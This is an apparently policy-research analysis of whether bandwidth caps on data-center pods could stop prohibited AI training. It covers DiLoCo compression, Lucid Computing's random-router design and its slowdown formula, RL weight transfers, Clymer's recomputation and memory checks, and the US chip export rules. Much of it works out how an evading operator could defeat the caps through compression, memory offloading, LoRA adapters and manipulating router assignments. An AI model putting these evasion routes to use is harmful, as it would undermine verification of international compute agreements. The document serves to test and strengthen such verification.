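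Extra copies raise the loss more when the intervals are longer. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests of DiLoCo on the 512-million-parameter model, going from 8 copies to 32 raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.82 with 15 inner steps, and from 2.87 to 3.05 with 100. SparseLoCo did better in both cases but followed the same pattern. An operator under a low cap would want both many copies and long intervals, the combination that did worst in these tests. Charles and colleagues found that larger models also tolerate long intervals better, so the increase in loss at the scale of R1 could be much smaller.

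DiLoCo partly offsets these drawbacks by working well with larger batches than ordinary training does. Under the same study's formula, the best batch size roughly doubles when the number of model copies rises from one to eight. An operator with more chips could therefore use more data in each round and finish in fewer rounds.

### The gap to frontier training

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active decentralized network had about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data center. The computation used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that the growth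 can last that long.

Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to a shortage of chips, so the gap is weaker evidence about bandwidth caps than it might seem. Volunteers and small companies struggle to gather enough chips, while a government or large AI company that broke an agreement would already have them in its data centers. Epoch AI also expects that bandwidth will not limit the size of decentralized runs anytime soon, but this forecast is about runs over internet connections, which are often faster than the lowest proposed caps.

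### Which caps these methods would overcome

At 4 bits per value, an update for R1's 671 billion parameters is 336 GB. With 500 inner steps of 10 seconds each, the pods compute for about 83 minutes between synchronizations. Sending the update takes about 45 minutes at 125 MB/s and about 93 hours at 1 MB/s.

The table applies this to several caps. It assumes that every pod holds a full copy, a central server averages the updates, and the chips wait during each transfer. The last column starts from the 28 days the run would take without a cap.

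| Cap | Time to send one update | Slowdown, ordinary training | Slowdown, 500 steps and 4 bits | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 45 minutes | 1,070-fold | 1.5-fold | 43 days |
| 12.5 MB/s | 7.5 hours | 10,700-fold | 6-fold | 6 months |
| 4 MB/s | 23 hours | 34,000-fold | 18-fold | 1.4 years |
| 1 MB/s | 93 hours | 134,000-fold | 68-fold | 5 years |
| 125 KB/s | 31 days | 1.1 million-fold | 540-fold | 41 years |

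A cap of 125 MB/s would therefore do little to stop the training of a model that fits in one pod. Overlapping communication with computation could remove most of the remaining delay. If the operator divided R1 into 60 fragments, each would take about 45 seconds to send, which is within the five-step delay that Douillard and colleagues recommend. Without a central server, a ring all-reduce would nearly double the traffic and slow the run about twofold, which is far from prohibitive.

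Charles and colleagues reached a similar result by simulating a 671-billion-parameter model directly. With 300 inner steps of 20 seconds each, a link of about 210 MB/s (1.7 Gb/s) was enough for the chips to spend half their time computing. That figure matches a calculation that assumes 16-bit updates, so 4-bit updates should need a quarter as much bandwidth.

These methods are not enough at 1 MB/s. Overlap can't help much when sending takes 67 times as long as computing. To spend half their time computing, the pods would have to train separately for more than 33,000 steps between synchronizations, and they would synchronize only about seven times in the whole run. The longest interval in the DiLoCo experiments described here was 500 steps.

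Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile run at today's pace of progress is about 4.5 months, and even at 12.5 MB/s the run would take longer than that. If an agreement slowed progress enough to make a 740-day run worthwhile, the cap would have to be below about 2.6 MB/s to make the run too long. The R1 pod needs 1.44 MB/s for text, so only a narrow range of caps, from 1.44 to about 2.6 MB/s, would allow text services and still make the run too long.

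Better compression or more chips could close that range. If new compression methods reached Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold reduction, a 1 MB/s cap would slow the run only 14-fold, to about 13 months. At 1 MB/s, an operator with 2.6 times as many pods could process 2.6 times as much data per round and finish in 740 days, if the larger batches and extra copies did not harm the model too much. The run would still use 68 times as many chip-hours as it would without a cap, so only an operator with a great deal of spare hardware could do this.

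Covenant-72B's method would instead be slowed by the data each pod has to receive. Its compressed update for R1 would be only 18 GB, but in a run with 20 pods, each pod would have to receive the other 19 pods' updates, or about 350 GB. At 125 MB/s that would take 46 minutes, while the 30 inner steps take 5 minutes, so the cap would slow the run about tenfold. A server could merge the updates before sending them on, but different pods would mostly select different values, so the merged update would be much larger than any single one. A limit on incoming data is therefore useful even if the outgoing limit is stricter.

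Even a low bandwidth cap would not prevent the training of smaller models. An update for a 72.7-billion-parameter model takes up 36 GB at 4 bits, and the servers in the Covenant-72B run took about 40 seconds per inner step. If they exchanged updates every 500 inner steps, a cap of 1 MB/s would slow the run less than threefold.

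## Models of training across restricted pods

An operator training a model too large for one pod has to use pipeline parallelism between pods. Lucid Computing built the traffic-shaping design it published in August 2026 around this constraint. The company estimates that the design would slow training by a factor of at least 350 for a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size its pods are meant to serve.

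That estimate deserves a close check. Lucid Computing has a commercial interest in the result because it develops verification products, including tools that check where chips are and how much power they draw. Anthropic's Claude generated the analysis, and nobody had built the design or tried to defeat it. The estimate comes from a short formula, so readers can recalculate it.

### Sending requests to random pods

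Each pod is a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs. A traffic shaper limits it to 125 MB/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. Pods have no direct links to one another, and every request arrives through a router that picks a pod at random from a group of at least 100.

The router interferes with pipeline parallelism because a pod cannot address the pod that holds the next group of layers. A pod can return results to the outside program that sent the request, but that program cannot choose which pod receives its next request. If one pod in 16 holds the right layers, the program has to send the same data an average of 16 times to reach one of those pods.

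An operator could avoid this penalty by storing every layer in every pod, but a 60-trillion-parameter model is far too large for that. The router therefore works only while the pods' memory is small compared with the model.

### The formula, term by term

Lucid Computing compares the rate at which a pod could process tokens in an unrestricted training run, τ₀, with the rate its link allows. It assumes that training takes 24 trillion operations per token, or six for each of the 4 trillion parameters that this mixture-of-experts model uses on any one token. It also assumes that the rack achieves 288,000 trillion operations per second, which is 40 percent of its listed 8-bit speed. Dividing this speed by the operations per token gives a τ₀ of 12,000 tokens per second.

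Each pod holds one pipeline stage, and S is the number of stages. At 8 bytes per parameter, the model's training state takes up 480 TB. A rack has 30.5 TB of memory if the operator uses both the GPUs' own memory and the memory attached to the rack's main processors, so one copy of the model needs 16 pods. The 16 stages have 15 boundaries between them, and each token crosses every boundary once in each direction, which makes 2(S − 1) = 30 crossings.

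The amount of data per token at each crossing is b. Lucid Computing assumes that a layer's output has 16,384 values of two bytes each, so b is 32,768 bytes, or about 32 KB. The 30 crossings together carry about 1 MB per token.

The last two terms are the cap, β, and the share of pods that hold a given stage, f. With 16 stages and one stage per pod, f is 1/16. Only that share of the data reaches a pod that can use it, so the useful bandwidth is f × β, or about 7.8 MB/s per pod. At 1 MB per token, each pod can process about 8 tokens per second. The slowdown is τ₀ divided by that rate:

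slowdown ≥ τ₀ × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × β)

12,000 × 30 × 32,768 ÷ (1/16 × 125,000,000) ≈ 1,500

Without random routing, f is 1 and the slowdown falls to about 94. If the operator also compresses the intermediate results fourfold, it falls to about 24. With the router in place, fourfold compression gives a slowdown of about 370, on which the company bases its headline figure of 350.

The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that the pods never wait for one another, that no hardware fails and that coordination outside the pods adds no overhead. Dividing the model into smaller stages would not help the operator, because with 160 stages each pod could hold ten, and the chance of reaching a useful pod would still be one in 16.

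More conventional methods would be much slower. If the operator sent the model's parameters to every pod as they were needed, each pod would receive 120 TB per training step, which would take 11 days for about 9 seconds of computing. If the operator kept the parameters in place but synchronized gradients at every step, each step would take more than 7 hours. An evader would therefore synchronize rarely and use a pipeline within each copy of the model, which is the case the formula describes.

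### Errors in the analysis

The value of τ₀ is probably twice what it should be. NVIDIA lists the rack's 8-bit speed as 720,000 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a feature that skips some of the arithmetic when enough values are zero and that ordinary training does not usually benefit from. SemiAnalysis gives 5,000 trillion operations per second for each GPU without sparsity, which works out to half the listed speed for the rack. On that basis τ₀ is 6,000, and every slowdown is about half as large. The main estimate falls from 1,500 to 750, and the minimum from 350 to about 185. The original value of τ₀ would be right for an operator who trained in 4-bit precision, because the rack reaches 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity.

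The restricted run takes just as long after this correction, because the cap allows about 8 tokens per second per pod however fast the chips are. A lower τ₀ only means the unrestricted run would have taken longer. A slowdown factor can therefore be misleading, since faster chips raise it without lengthening the restricted run.

The same mistake affects the inference estimate that Lucid Computing used to set the cap. At the lower speed, a pod could read about 225,000 tokens per second instead of 450,000, so it would need half as much incoming bandwidth. The verifier could therefore halve the cap, which would restore the original slowdown and leave the same headroom for inference.

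The analysis also treats the traffic needed to synchronize different copies of the model as negligible, although its figure for that traffic, about 2 MB per token, is about twice the pipeline traffic of 1 MB per token. The 2 MB figure seems too high. If each copy processes 4 million tokens per step and synchronizes every 100 steps, as the analysis assumes elsewhere, sending one byte for each of the 60 trillion parameters comes to 150 KB per token. Leaving out synchronization traffic favors the evader, so the estimate is still a minimum, but the mistake is another reason to check the whole calculation independently.

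### How far compression could go

Lucid Computing bases its minimum on fourfold compression and treats eightfold compression as speculative at this scale. Experiments with smaller models have used more compression. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) trained models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters in which each stage learns its own way to compress the data it sends. Sixteenfold compression raised the loss of the smallest model by about 0.08. They also found that about 250 dimensions contained 99 percent of the signal in 1,024-dimensional outputs, which suggests that fourfold compression discards very little.

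Hundredfold compression is possible but seems to harm the model more. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that all did worse than training without compression. For models of 2 and 3.5 billion parameters with at least eight stages, the paper's own method raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.30. Pluralis's kind of compression raised it by 0.40 to 0.45, and the gap kept growing during training. Pluralis's shorter run may therefore have made its method look less harmful than it is.

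These losses are several times the 0.07 gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training in the earlier 512-million-parameter experiment, though the models and data were different. Compression errors also accumulate as data passes through each stage, and nobody has published a test near 60 trillion parameters. Fourfold compression seems a reasonable assumption for someone evading the limits today, but it is not a safe upper limit.

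The table applies the formula to different levels of compression, using Lucid Computing's τ₀ of 12,000. The run lengths assume 40 trillion tokens and 10,000 pods (720,000 GPUs).

| Compression | Slowdown with random routing | Length of the run | Slowdown without random routing | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500-fold | 16 years | 94-fold | 1 year |
| 4-fold | 370-fold | 4 years | 24-fold | 3 months |
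| 16-fold | 94-fold | 1 year | 6-fold | 3 weeks |
| 100-fold | 15-fold | 2 months | None | 4–8 days |

These run times exclude the time needed to synchronize 625 copies of the model and ignore any loss of quality. Even so, the cap alone would not stop an operator with this many pods from finishing within a year. With the router and fourfold compression, the run would take about twice as long as 740 days, the longest run that Rahman considers worthwhile under an agreement. Sixteenfold compression would bring it within that limit.

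### Keeping the router random

The router multiplies the slowdown by 16, so the estimate depends heavily on whether it works. Lucid Computing considers the assignment of pods to routers the greatest weakness of this measure. If the operator could put pods with the same layers behind one router, it would no longer matter which of them received a request, and f would return to 1. The company recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and change the assignment periodically. After each change, an evader would need 30 to 70 hours to move a pod's share of the training state through the capped link. With weekly changes, these transfers would take roughly 18 to 42 percent of the link's time.

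The argument also assumes that data sent to the wrong pod uses up that pod's incoming allowance, so the router would have to deliver each request in full. Lucid Computing calls this part of its reasoning heuristic and has not proved that every scheme incurs the same penalty.

Random routing may need exceptions for busy pods. In one design option, an overloaded pod could signal the router to stop sending it new requests for a short time, such as 10 seconds. The number of pods paused at once would need a limit, because an evader could use the pauses to influence where requests go. Lucid Computing says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

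Lucid Computing's planned tests can resolve only some of these questions. The company intends to include a traffic shaper and random routing in its testbed, which has two servers with eight H100s each. If each server is a pod, a random request will reach the right pod half the time. An attack might reveal a flaw in the router, but the tests can't measure a sixteenfold penalty in a group of 100 pods.

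A stricter limit on outgoing data could replace the router for pods that produce only text. An intermediate result has to leave one pod before it can enter another, so an outgoing cap would slow training whether or not the routing was random. A cap of 4 MB/s, about twice what text needs, would let each pod process only about 4 tokens per second in training. By the same formula, training would slow about 2,950-fold without compression or 740-fold with fourfold compression, twice the slowdown of the original design. AI agents would also not have to resend their whole history to a new pod at every step. Services that return images or large numbers of embeddings would need a higher outgoing limit, so their pods would still need the router.

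### Memory as a second limit

The formula gives no slowdown when S is 1, because a model that fits in one pod has no stages to connect. At 8 bytes per parameter, the 13.5 TB of GPU memory in a GB200 rack can hold the training state of a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters. Using the CPU memory as well raises that to 3.8 trillion, nearly two-thirds the size of the model the pod is supposed to serve. At the more conventional 16 bytes per parameter, the limits would be about 840 billion and 1.9 trillion.

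Below these sizes, data has to cross the pod boundary only to synchronize separate copies of the model. With 4-bit updates and 500 ten-second steps between synchronizations, a cap of 125 MB/s would slow the training of a 1.7-trillion-parameter model about 2.4-fold and a 3.8-trillion-parameter model about fourfold. The router would also matter much less, because every pod would need the same update.

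Lucid Computing does not claim to prevent this kind of training, so its design would not be enough to enforce the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which limits training for models of any size. The design would suit an agreement that allowed models up to the current size and tried to prevent much larger ones.

The protection increases gradually as models grow beyond the one-pod limit. Lucid Computing notes that its estimate would be lower for a model only twice the size of current ones, but does not calculate it. The table gives that estimate, using the same τ₀ calculation, fourfold compression and 30.5 TB per pod. It assumes that every model uses one-fifteenth of its parameters for each token and has layers of the same width.

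| Parameters | Training state | Pods per copy | Slowdown with random routing | Slowdown without random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 trillion | 30 TB | 1 | None from this formula | None from this formula |
| 6 trillion | 48 TB | 2 | 25-fold | 16-fold |
| 12 trillion | 96 TB | 4 | 74-fold | 24-fold |
| 60 trillion | 480 TB | 16 | 370-fold | 24-fold |

The slowdown would be only about 25-fold for a new model the same size as the one the pod serves, or about 12-fold after correcting for sparsity. Smaller models also tend to have narrower layers, which would reduce their slowdown further. The headline estimate of 350-fold therefore applies only to an evader who tries to train a model far larger than the one the pod serves.

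Adding memory to the pods would weaken the design more than raising the bandwidth cap by the same factor. If the operator doubled each pod's memory to 61 TB, the 60-trillion-parameter model would need only eight stages, so each token would cross fewer boundaries. One pod in eight would also hold any given stage, so more of the traffic would reach a useful pod. Without compression, these two effects would cut the slowdown from 1,500-fold to about 350-fold, whereas doubling the cap would cut it only to about 750-fold.

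New racks already have more memory. NVIDIA lists 37 TB of total memory for the GB300 rack, enough to hold the training state of a 4.6-trillion-parameter model at 8 bytes per parameter.

An inspector would have to count the servers' main memory as well as GPU memory. In *MegaTrain*, for example, a single GPU trained a model by keeping the training state in 1.5 TB of the server's main memory and loading one layer at a time onto the GPU. *SuperOffload* (2025) reports efficient training of a 200-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs paired with NVIDIA's Grace processors, which the GB200 rack also uses. These results support Lucid Computing's decision to count the main processors' memory as available to an evader.

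Ordinary drives can also hold training state, but they are slower. *MLP-Offload* (2025) describes a system that keeps the optimizer's values on a server's local drives when they don't fit in main memory. *GreedySnake* (2025) explains that the server then has to read and rewrite those values for every update, over a connection that typically carries only a few gigabytes per second. In tests of fine-tuning on one GPU, *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) found that using drives reduced the main memory needed by 60 to 80 percent and training speed by 30 to 50 percent. Adding more drives recovered some of the speed.

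That loss would discourage an ordinary developer but might not matter to an evader under a tight cap. If the chips already spend most of their time waiting for the network, slow drives can read and write much of their data during that time. Lucid Computing recommends that operators declare their storage, that the agreement limit it and that inspectors check it.

More efficient training software could have the same effect as extra memory. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) explains that the Muon optimizer, for example, keeps one running value for most parameters, while the common Adam optimizer keeps two. In the 16-byte scheme, this would save up to 4 bytes per parameter. Lucid Computing's assumption of 8 bytes already allows for such savings, but 8 bytes is not a physical minimum.

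Smaller pods could still train models. Inference at 8-bit precision takes about one byte of memory per parameter, and Lucid Computing assumes that training takes eight, so a pod with just enough memory to serve a model could train one an eighth as large. In practice, a pod also needs memory for users' requests, and using that memory for training would allow a larger model.

In a second phase, Lucid Computing would add network taps and recomputation to catch training inside a pod. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related device that would capture traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world for later checks. Recomputation would be harder to set up than a bandwidth cap, partly because GPUs do not always produce the same result when they repeat a calculation.

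### Why hidden sites are a different problem

In Rahman's simulation, cutting each site's bandwidth from 100 to 10 Mb/s (12.5 to 1.25 MB/s) raised the cost of a training run across undeclared sites about ninetyfold, but Rahman judged caps on internet connections unenforceable. That objection does not apply to declared data centers, because the verifier knows which links to limit. Inspectors there could also check how much memory and storage each pod had.

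Extra costs would also affect the two kinds of evader differently. An operator of undeclared sites would have to obtain more chips without attracting attention. The operator of a declared data center might already have enough chips, but would lose the income from the services they normally provide. Lucid Computing estimates that, with a 370-fold slowdown, the diverted GPU time would be worth $50 billion to $100 billion. A government that wanted the model badly enough might accept that cost.

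Lucid Computing acknowledges that its system cannot verify what happens on undeclared hardware. An operator who found the cap too restrictive could try to move chips out of the declared data center, so the verifier would have to track the chips as well as the links between them.

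## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning under a bandwidth limit

The slowdown estimates above apply to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset) and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Both can work with far less traffic between pods than pretraining, which weakens the case for a bandwidth cap.

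### What has to cross the boundary

A typical round of RL has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at each task, such as a math problem.
2. A program scores the attempts, for example by checking the final answer or running the code.
3. The trainer, the group of chips that updates the model, compares attempts at the same task and adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely.
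4. The trainer sends the new parameters, also called weights, to the chips that write the attempts.

Generating attempts is ordinary inference. The pods that do it don't need to communicate with each other, since each one only receives weights and returns text and scores. Only the third step computes gradients, and these can stay inside one pod if the training state fits there.

Generating attempts also takes most of a run's time, often more than 90 percent according to Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs*. Epoch AI explains that generation needs more GPU-hours than updating the model, despite requiring less arithmetic, because memory speed limits it.

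The arithmetic can be split more evenly between inference and updates. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed computing budget in experiments with small models. The best results often came from spending about 72 percent of the computation on updates when simple rules scored the attempts, and about 45 percent when a second model scored them. A run can therefore use most of its chips for inference even if updates take much of the arithmetic.

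### INTELLECT-2

In December 2025, Epoch AI described Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 as the largest decentralized RL run to date. The run started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). One central cluster updated the model, while volunteers' machines around the world generated attempts at math and coding problems. Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems, to make eight updates to the model.

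Sending the 62 GB of weights to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, or about 74 MB/s. No machine had to wait for the transfer, because the machines kept generating attempts with weights that were two rounds old. The trainer needed about 22 minutes per round, so the next batch of attempts was usually ready in time.

Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s would therefore not have slowed this run, since the weights would have arrived in about 8 minutes. At 1 MB/s they would have taken 17 hours. The return traffic was much smaller. Even if every attempt had been 10,000 tokens long, the longest target in the run, a full batch would have been about 82 MB at two bytes per token.

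Generating attempts at the problems used four to four and a half times as much computation as updating the model. One reason is that the system discarded any problem on which all the attempts received the same score, because such a problem provides no training signal. The machines had to keep generating attempts until they had a full batch of useful problems. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this inference to take up a larger share of the computation as models work on harder tasks.

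The model improved only slightly. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of RL, which left less room for improvement. So although INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that slow links can keep an RL run supplied with data, it is weak evidence of how much such a run can improve a model's abilities.

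### Fourteen Macs and one GPU

Pluralis's run in 2026 used a smaller model and much slower connections, and the model improved far more. Miahi trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters to answer biomedical questions by searching 16 million research-paper abstracts. Fourteen Macs in four countries generated the attempted answers, and a single B200 GPU updated the model. All the data went over ordinary internet connections through a cloud storage service. After 444 updates, the model's accuracy on questions not used in training had risen from 29 to 63 percent.

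The trainer published new weights about every ten minutes. A full copy was 9 GB, but the trainer sent only the values that had changed, a median of 82 MB per update, or about 0.14 MB/s on average. A 1 MB/s cap would deliver each update in 82 seconds, and even Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s cap would deliver it in 11 minutes, which is close to the interval between updates. None of the proposed caps would have slowed this run much.

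The setup has limits that matter for larger models, because every Mac had to hold the whole model and one GPU did all the updates. Miahi stopped at 14 Macs because one B200 couldn't keep up with more. A larger run would need a larger trainer, and eventually one that spans several pods.

### How old the weights can be

The trainer keeps updating the model while new weights are in transit, so the attempts come from an older version. Learning can become unstable if the two versions differ too much. Epoch AI reports that attempts often come from weights two to five steps behind the current ones. Before the main INTELLECT-2 run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that it learned as well with a delay of four rounds as with none. They also found larger models less stable to train, so a model the size of R1 may tolerate less delay.

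Miahi's trainer rejected attempts from weights more than three versions old. The typical attempt it used came from weights two versions (about eight updates) old. The Macs also ran the model at lower precision than the trainer, which widened the gap between the probabilities the two machines gave each token. To keep learning stable, the trainer ignored a token if these probabilities differed by more than 0.2 and the update would have pushed them further apart. In steady operation, this removed about 0.3 percent of tokens.

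These limits are measured in updates or rounds, not hours, so a longer round leaves more time to deliver the weights. A slow link is therefore less of a problem when each attempt takes a long time, as it does for AI agents that work through many steps.

### Sending new weights to a large model's pods

For a model the size of R1, sending the weights is the main bottleneck. The table assumes that the trainer fits in one pod and sends each version of the weights once, to a relay that copies it to all the other pods. Both published runs used relays or shared storage in this way.

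| What the trainer sends | Size | At 125 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, at one byte each | 671 GB | 90 minutes | 8 days | 62 days |
| Only the values that changed | 6 GB | 49 seconds | 1.7 hours | 14 hours |
| A small LoRA adapter | 5 GB | 42 seconds | 1.5 hours | 12 hours |

The lower caps would be a serious obstacle if every update required sending a full copy of the weights. Miahi's run used 100 versions of the weights. Sending 100 full copies of R1 would take 6 days at 125 MB/s but more than two years at 1 MB/s. At 1 MB/s, one copy would take eight days, so if the model could tolerate a delay of four rounds, each round would have to last at least two days to avoid waiting for the transfer.

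Sending only the values that changed removes most of that obstacle. The second row assumes the same 110-fold saving as in Miahi's run, which would cut the time to send 100 versions at 1 MB/s to about a week. The saving comes from rounding. The trainer stores each parameter at high precision, and a single RL update moves it only slightly. The chips that write attempts use a 16-bit copy, in which a value changes only if the parameter moves by roughly 1/256 of its size, so most values stay the same after an update and don't need to be sent.

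Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how much the weights change during reinforcement learning in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99 percent of the 16-bit values stayed the same after one update, and more than 98 percent after eight. For a 7-billion-parameter model, sending only the changes cut each transfer from 14 GB to about 108 MB, and the receiving machines rebuilt the new weights exactly. Nobody has published a similar measurement for a model near R1's size, so the 6 GB in the table is an extrapolation. This method would probably save less in pretraining, which normally makes much larger updates.

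LoRA (low-rank adaptation) requires sending little data because it trains few parameters. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each large table of parameters, the adapter has two thin tables whose product is the correction to the original. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million values, while two thin tables of 8,192 by 16 have about 262,000 in total, or 0.4 percent as many. An adapter for R1 with that ratio would have 2.6 billion values and take up about 5 GB. An adapter this small can hold only limited new information, so LoRA is better suited to adapting a model than to training one from scratch.

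LoRA also needs much less memory, because the chips store gradients and optimizer values only for the adapter. This undermines Lucid Computing's safeguard of limiting each pod's memory. The parameters of the company's six-trillion-parameter model take up 6 TB, and training a LoRA adapter would add about 0.4 TB of training state, plus working space for intermediate results. A rack with 13.5 TB of GPU memory could therefore fine-tune the model it serves without sending anything across the boundary.

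### When the trainer needs several pods

A cap would have more effect on RL runs that are too large for a single training pod. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, updates account for about 18 percent of the computation. At the 35 percent utilization assumed earlier, one GB300 rack would need about five and a half months to do the updates for an RL run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Finishing sooner, or training for longer, would require several training pods that exchange updates.

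Miahi and Belilovsky also tested this kind of exchange by combining DiLoCo with their method of sending only visible changes. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on four trainers. The models learned about as well as with plain DiLoCo, and each exchange for the largest model shrank from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. But the trainers could make only four to eight updates between exchanges, compared with up to 500 in pretraining, because the attempts would otherwise become too outdated.

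That difference makes low caps much more effective. At the same compression, each exchange for R1 would be about 156 GB, which would take 21 minutes to send at 125 MB/s and 43 hours at 1 MB/s. If eight updates take 22 minutes, as they did in INTELLECT-2, a 125 MB/s cap would slow the training pods about twofold and a 1 MB/s cap about 120-fold. An operator who trained only a LoRA adapter would be slowed about fivefold at 1 MB/s. A cap near 1 MB/s could therefore still limit the largest RL runs, unless small adapters could achieve the same results.

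### How much of frontier training is reinforcement learning

Developers have not published enough to show how they divide their computation between pretraining and RL. Epoch AI describes the data on how RL scales as thin. The available evidence suggests that RL accounts for a large part of recent progress, but not that it has replaced pretraining.

Some of that evidence comes from Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, the loss a model reaches before RL begins, which Kaplan (2026) published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Later stages of training seem to explain most of that rise, and a cap that stopped only pretraining would still have allowed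 those gains.

Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that this total includes RL, and worries that it is bad news for agreements that rely on tracking computing power. The total doesn't show how much of the computation was RL.

Other reports suggest that post-training computation is growing rapidly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of SemiAnalysis, attribute major recent gains to increases in RL computation. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that the later stages of frontier training are becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pretraining did by early 2023. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor used more computation on RL for its Composer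 1.5 model than was used to pretrain its base model. The article concludes that the same is true at frontier labs in general, but one company's disclosure is weak evidence for that.

Research on how best to divide compute between pretraining and RL gives mixed results. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget for a very small model grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining should receive the largest share, and that the best share for RL rises and then falls as the budget grows.

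RL accounts for a larger share of a developer's chip time than of its operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL operation takes twice as much chip time, so a project that devoted a third of its operations to RL would use half of its chip-hours on it. If a cap stopped pretraining but not RL, developers could keep improving their existing base models but could not build larger ones.

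### Checks that would complement a cap

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer (2026) argues that limits on communication alone would hardly slow RL, because so much of RL is inference. Clymer proposes three further checks and expects that any one of them, if strict enough, would make training impractical with current algorithms.

The first check is to recompute outputs. The verifier samples a server's traffic with network taps, runs the inputs through the declared model and compares the outputs. The verifier has to accept some mismatches, because chips don't always repeat a calculation exactly. In current prototypes, about 1 percent of the output could come from something other than the declared model without looking suspicious. Clymer thinks that figure has to fall below 0.01 percent. A reader objected that operators would have to share their models with an adversary.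 Clymer agreed that this is a big drawback but pointed to research on splitting a model so that the part the operator shares is useless without a small private part.

A verifier could also account for the servers' computation or memory by estimating how much the declared requests need and comparing that with what the hardware can provide. Clymer's threshold is more than 95 percent, which would leave little room for undeclared work. Accounting for computation would also help to detect training inside a single pod, which a bandwidth cap misses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log how they use all their GPU-hours, and argues that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is close to Clymer's threshold, although this system starts from company records and Clymer's starts from recomputed outputs.

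The remaining check is to wipe the servers' memory every few minutes, so that no undeclared model could stay there for long. This looks much harder than a daily wipe, since Amodo Design's method would need 43 minutes per wipe even without disks. The operator would also have to reload the approved model each time, and loading R1 in one minute would require a connection of about 11 GB/s. Clymer thinks frequent wipes may be impractical, because a verifier would have to confirm that the operator had erased more than 99.99 percent of a rack's memory.

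Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work under these checks, if they could find any. That estimate doesn't apply if AI systems are already speeding up research, since they might find such methods much sooner.

When Clymer first published the analysis, no known prototype met any of the three thresholds, and it was unclear whether governments could introduce such checks quickly. In a later note, Clymer judged that the checks could feasibly be developed on short notice and expected prototypes of some within a few months. Clymer listed memory accounting and output recomputation as probably workable, but did not include memory wipes. The forecast for recomputation depends on cutting the unexplained share of output a hundredfold.

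## What happened when export rules limited chip bandwidth

From October 2022 to November 2023, US export rules limited how fast an AI chip sold to China without a license could exchange data with other chips. This is the only large case of a government limiting the bandwidth of AI chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on one of the slower chips that NVIDIA designed to comply with the rules. But the limit was thousands of times milder than the proposed caps on pods, so the case is better evidence of how companies adapt than of whether such a cap would work.

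### A test with two parts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China, with a presumption that the bureau would deny most applications. The bureau wanted to keep the chips out of weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A chip needed a license only if it reached both of these thresholds:

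- a total data rate of at least 600 GB/s to and from other chips, counting both directions but not the chip's own memory
- a computing score of at least 4,800, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for example, scores exactly 4,800.

The bureau used the highest data rate listed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure and did not plan to measure rates itself. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a manufacturer could not comply by lowering the rate with a software setting that buyers could reverse.

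### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA complied by reducing bandwidth and leaving AI computing speed alone. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 also had slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models.

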